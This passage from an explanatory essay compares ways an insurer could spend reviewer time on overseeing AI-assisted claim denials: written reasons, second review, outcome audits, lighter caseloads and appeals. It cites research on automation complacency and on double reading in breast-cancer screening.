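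Completion rates don't measure how carefully people decide. If the system won't save a record without a reason, completion will always be 100%. Length is also a poor measure, because the auditors who wrote the longest memos were the least accurate and software can now lengthen any text. A manager who rewards either will get more words, and may get worse decisions if writing takes time away from reading. The reasons themselves are more useful for working out why reviewers missed a planted error, such as whether they never opened the letter or misunderstood the guideline.

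### What else the money could buy

The 25 hours a day could pay for other safeguards. The times per case here are invented, but they show the scale of the choice:

| Use of 25 staff hours a day | Time per case | What the insurer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | 3 minutes | A reason for all 500 determinations |
| Second review | 20 minutes | A full second reading of 75 claims |
| Outcome audits | 50 minutes | A thorough investigation of 30 closed claims |
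| Fewer cases per reviewer | 3 minutes | 12 minutes for each claim instead of nine |
| Better appeals | 60 minutes | 25 appeals with a proper hearing |

A second reviewer may have knowledge that the first lacks, which a reason field can't supply. But two people don't necessarily check better than one. The blog post on attention cites a 2018 study by Cymek in which pairs who received no individual feedback detected fewer automation failures than people working alone, perhaps because each relied on the other.

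A second reviewer may also be more likely to correct an AI's mistake than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed scans that either an AI or another radiologist had read first. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first reading if it came from the AI. If claims reviewers behave similarly, a wrong denial may be harder to correct once a colleague has signed it. The insurer could reduce this risk by hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second.

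Outcome audits cover accepted recommendations as well as overrides, and they can reveal a software fault that affects thousands of claims. Their results usually arrive too late to help the patients in the sample, although the insurer can still reimburse those patients. Better appeals help sooner and draw on evidence that may be available only from the patient, such as a letter that never reached the file. But they don't help the many people who don't appeal.

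A lighter caseload is the closest alternative to a reason field, since both add three minutes to each claim. A willing reviewer can use the extra time to read as far as page nine, but an unwilling one can waste it, and the extra time leaves no record. The planted-error test can compare the two if the insurer gives one group of reviewers the field and another a lighter caseload. A third group can test second review. Appeals need a separate measure, such as how many wrongly denied patients get their care in time, because the planted errors never reach a patient who could appeal.
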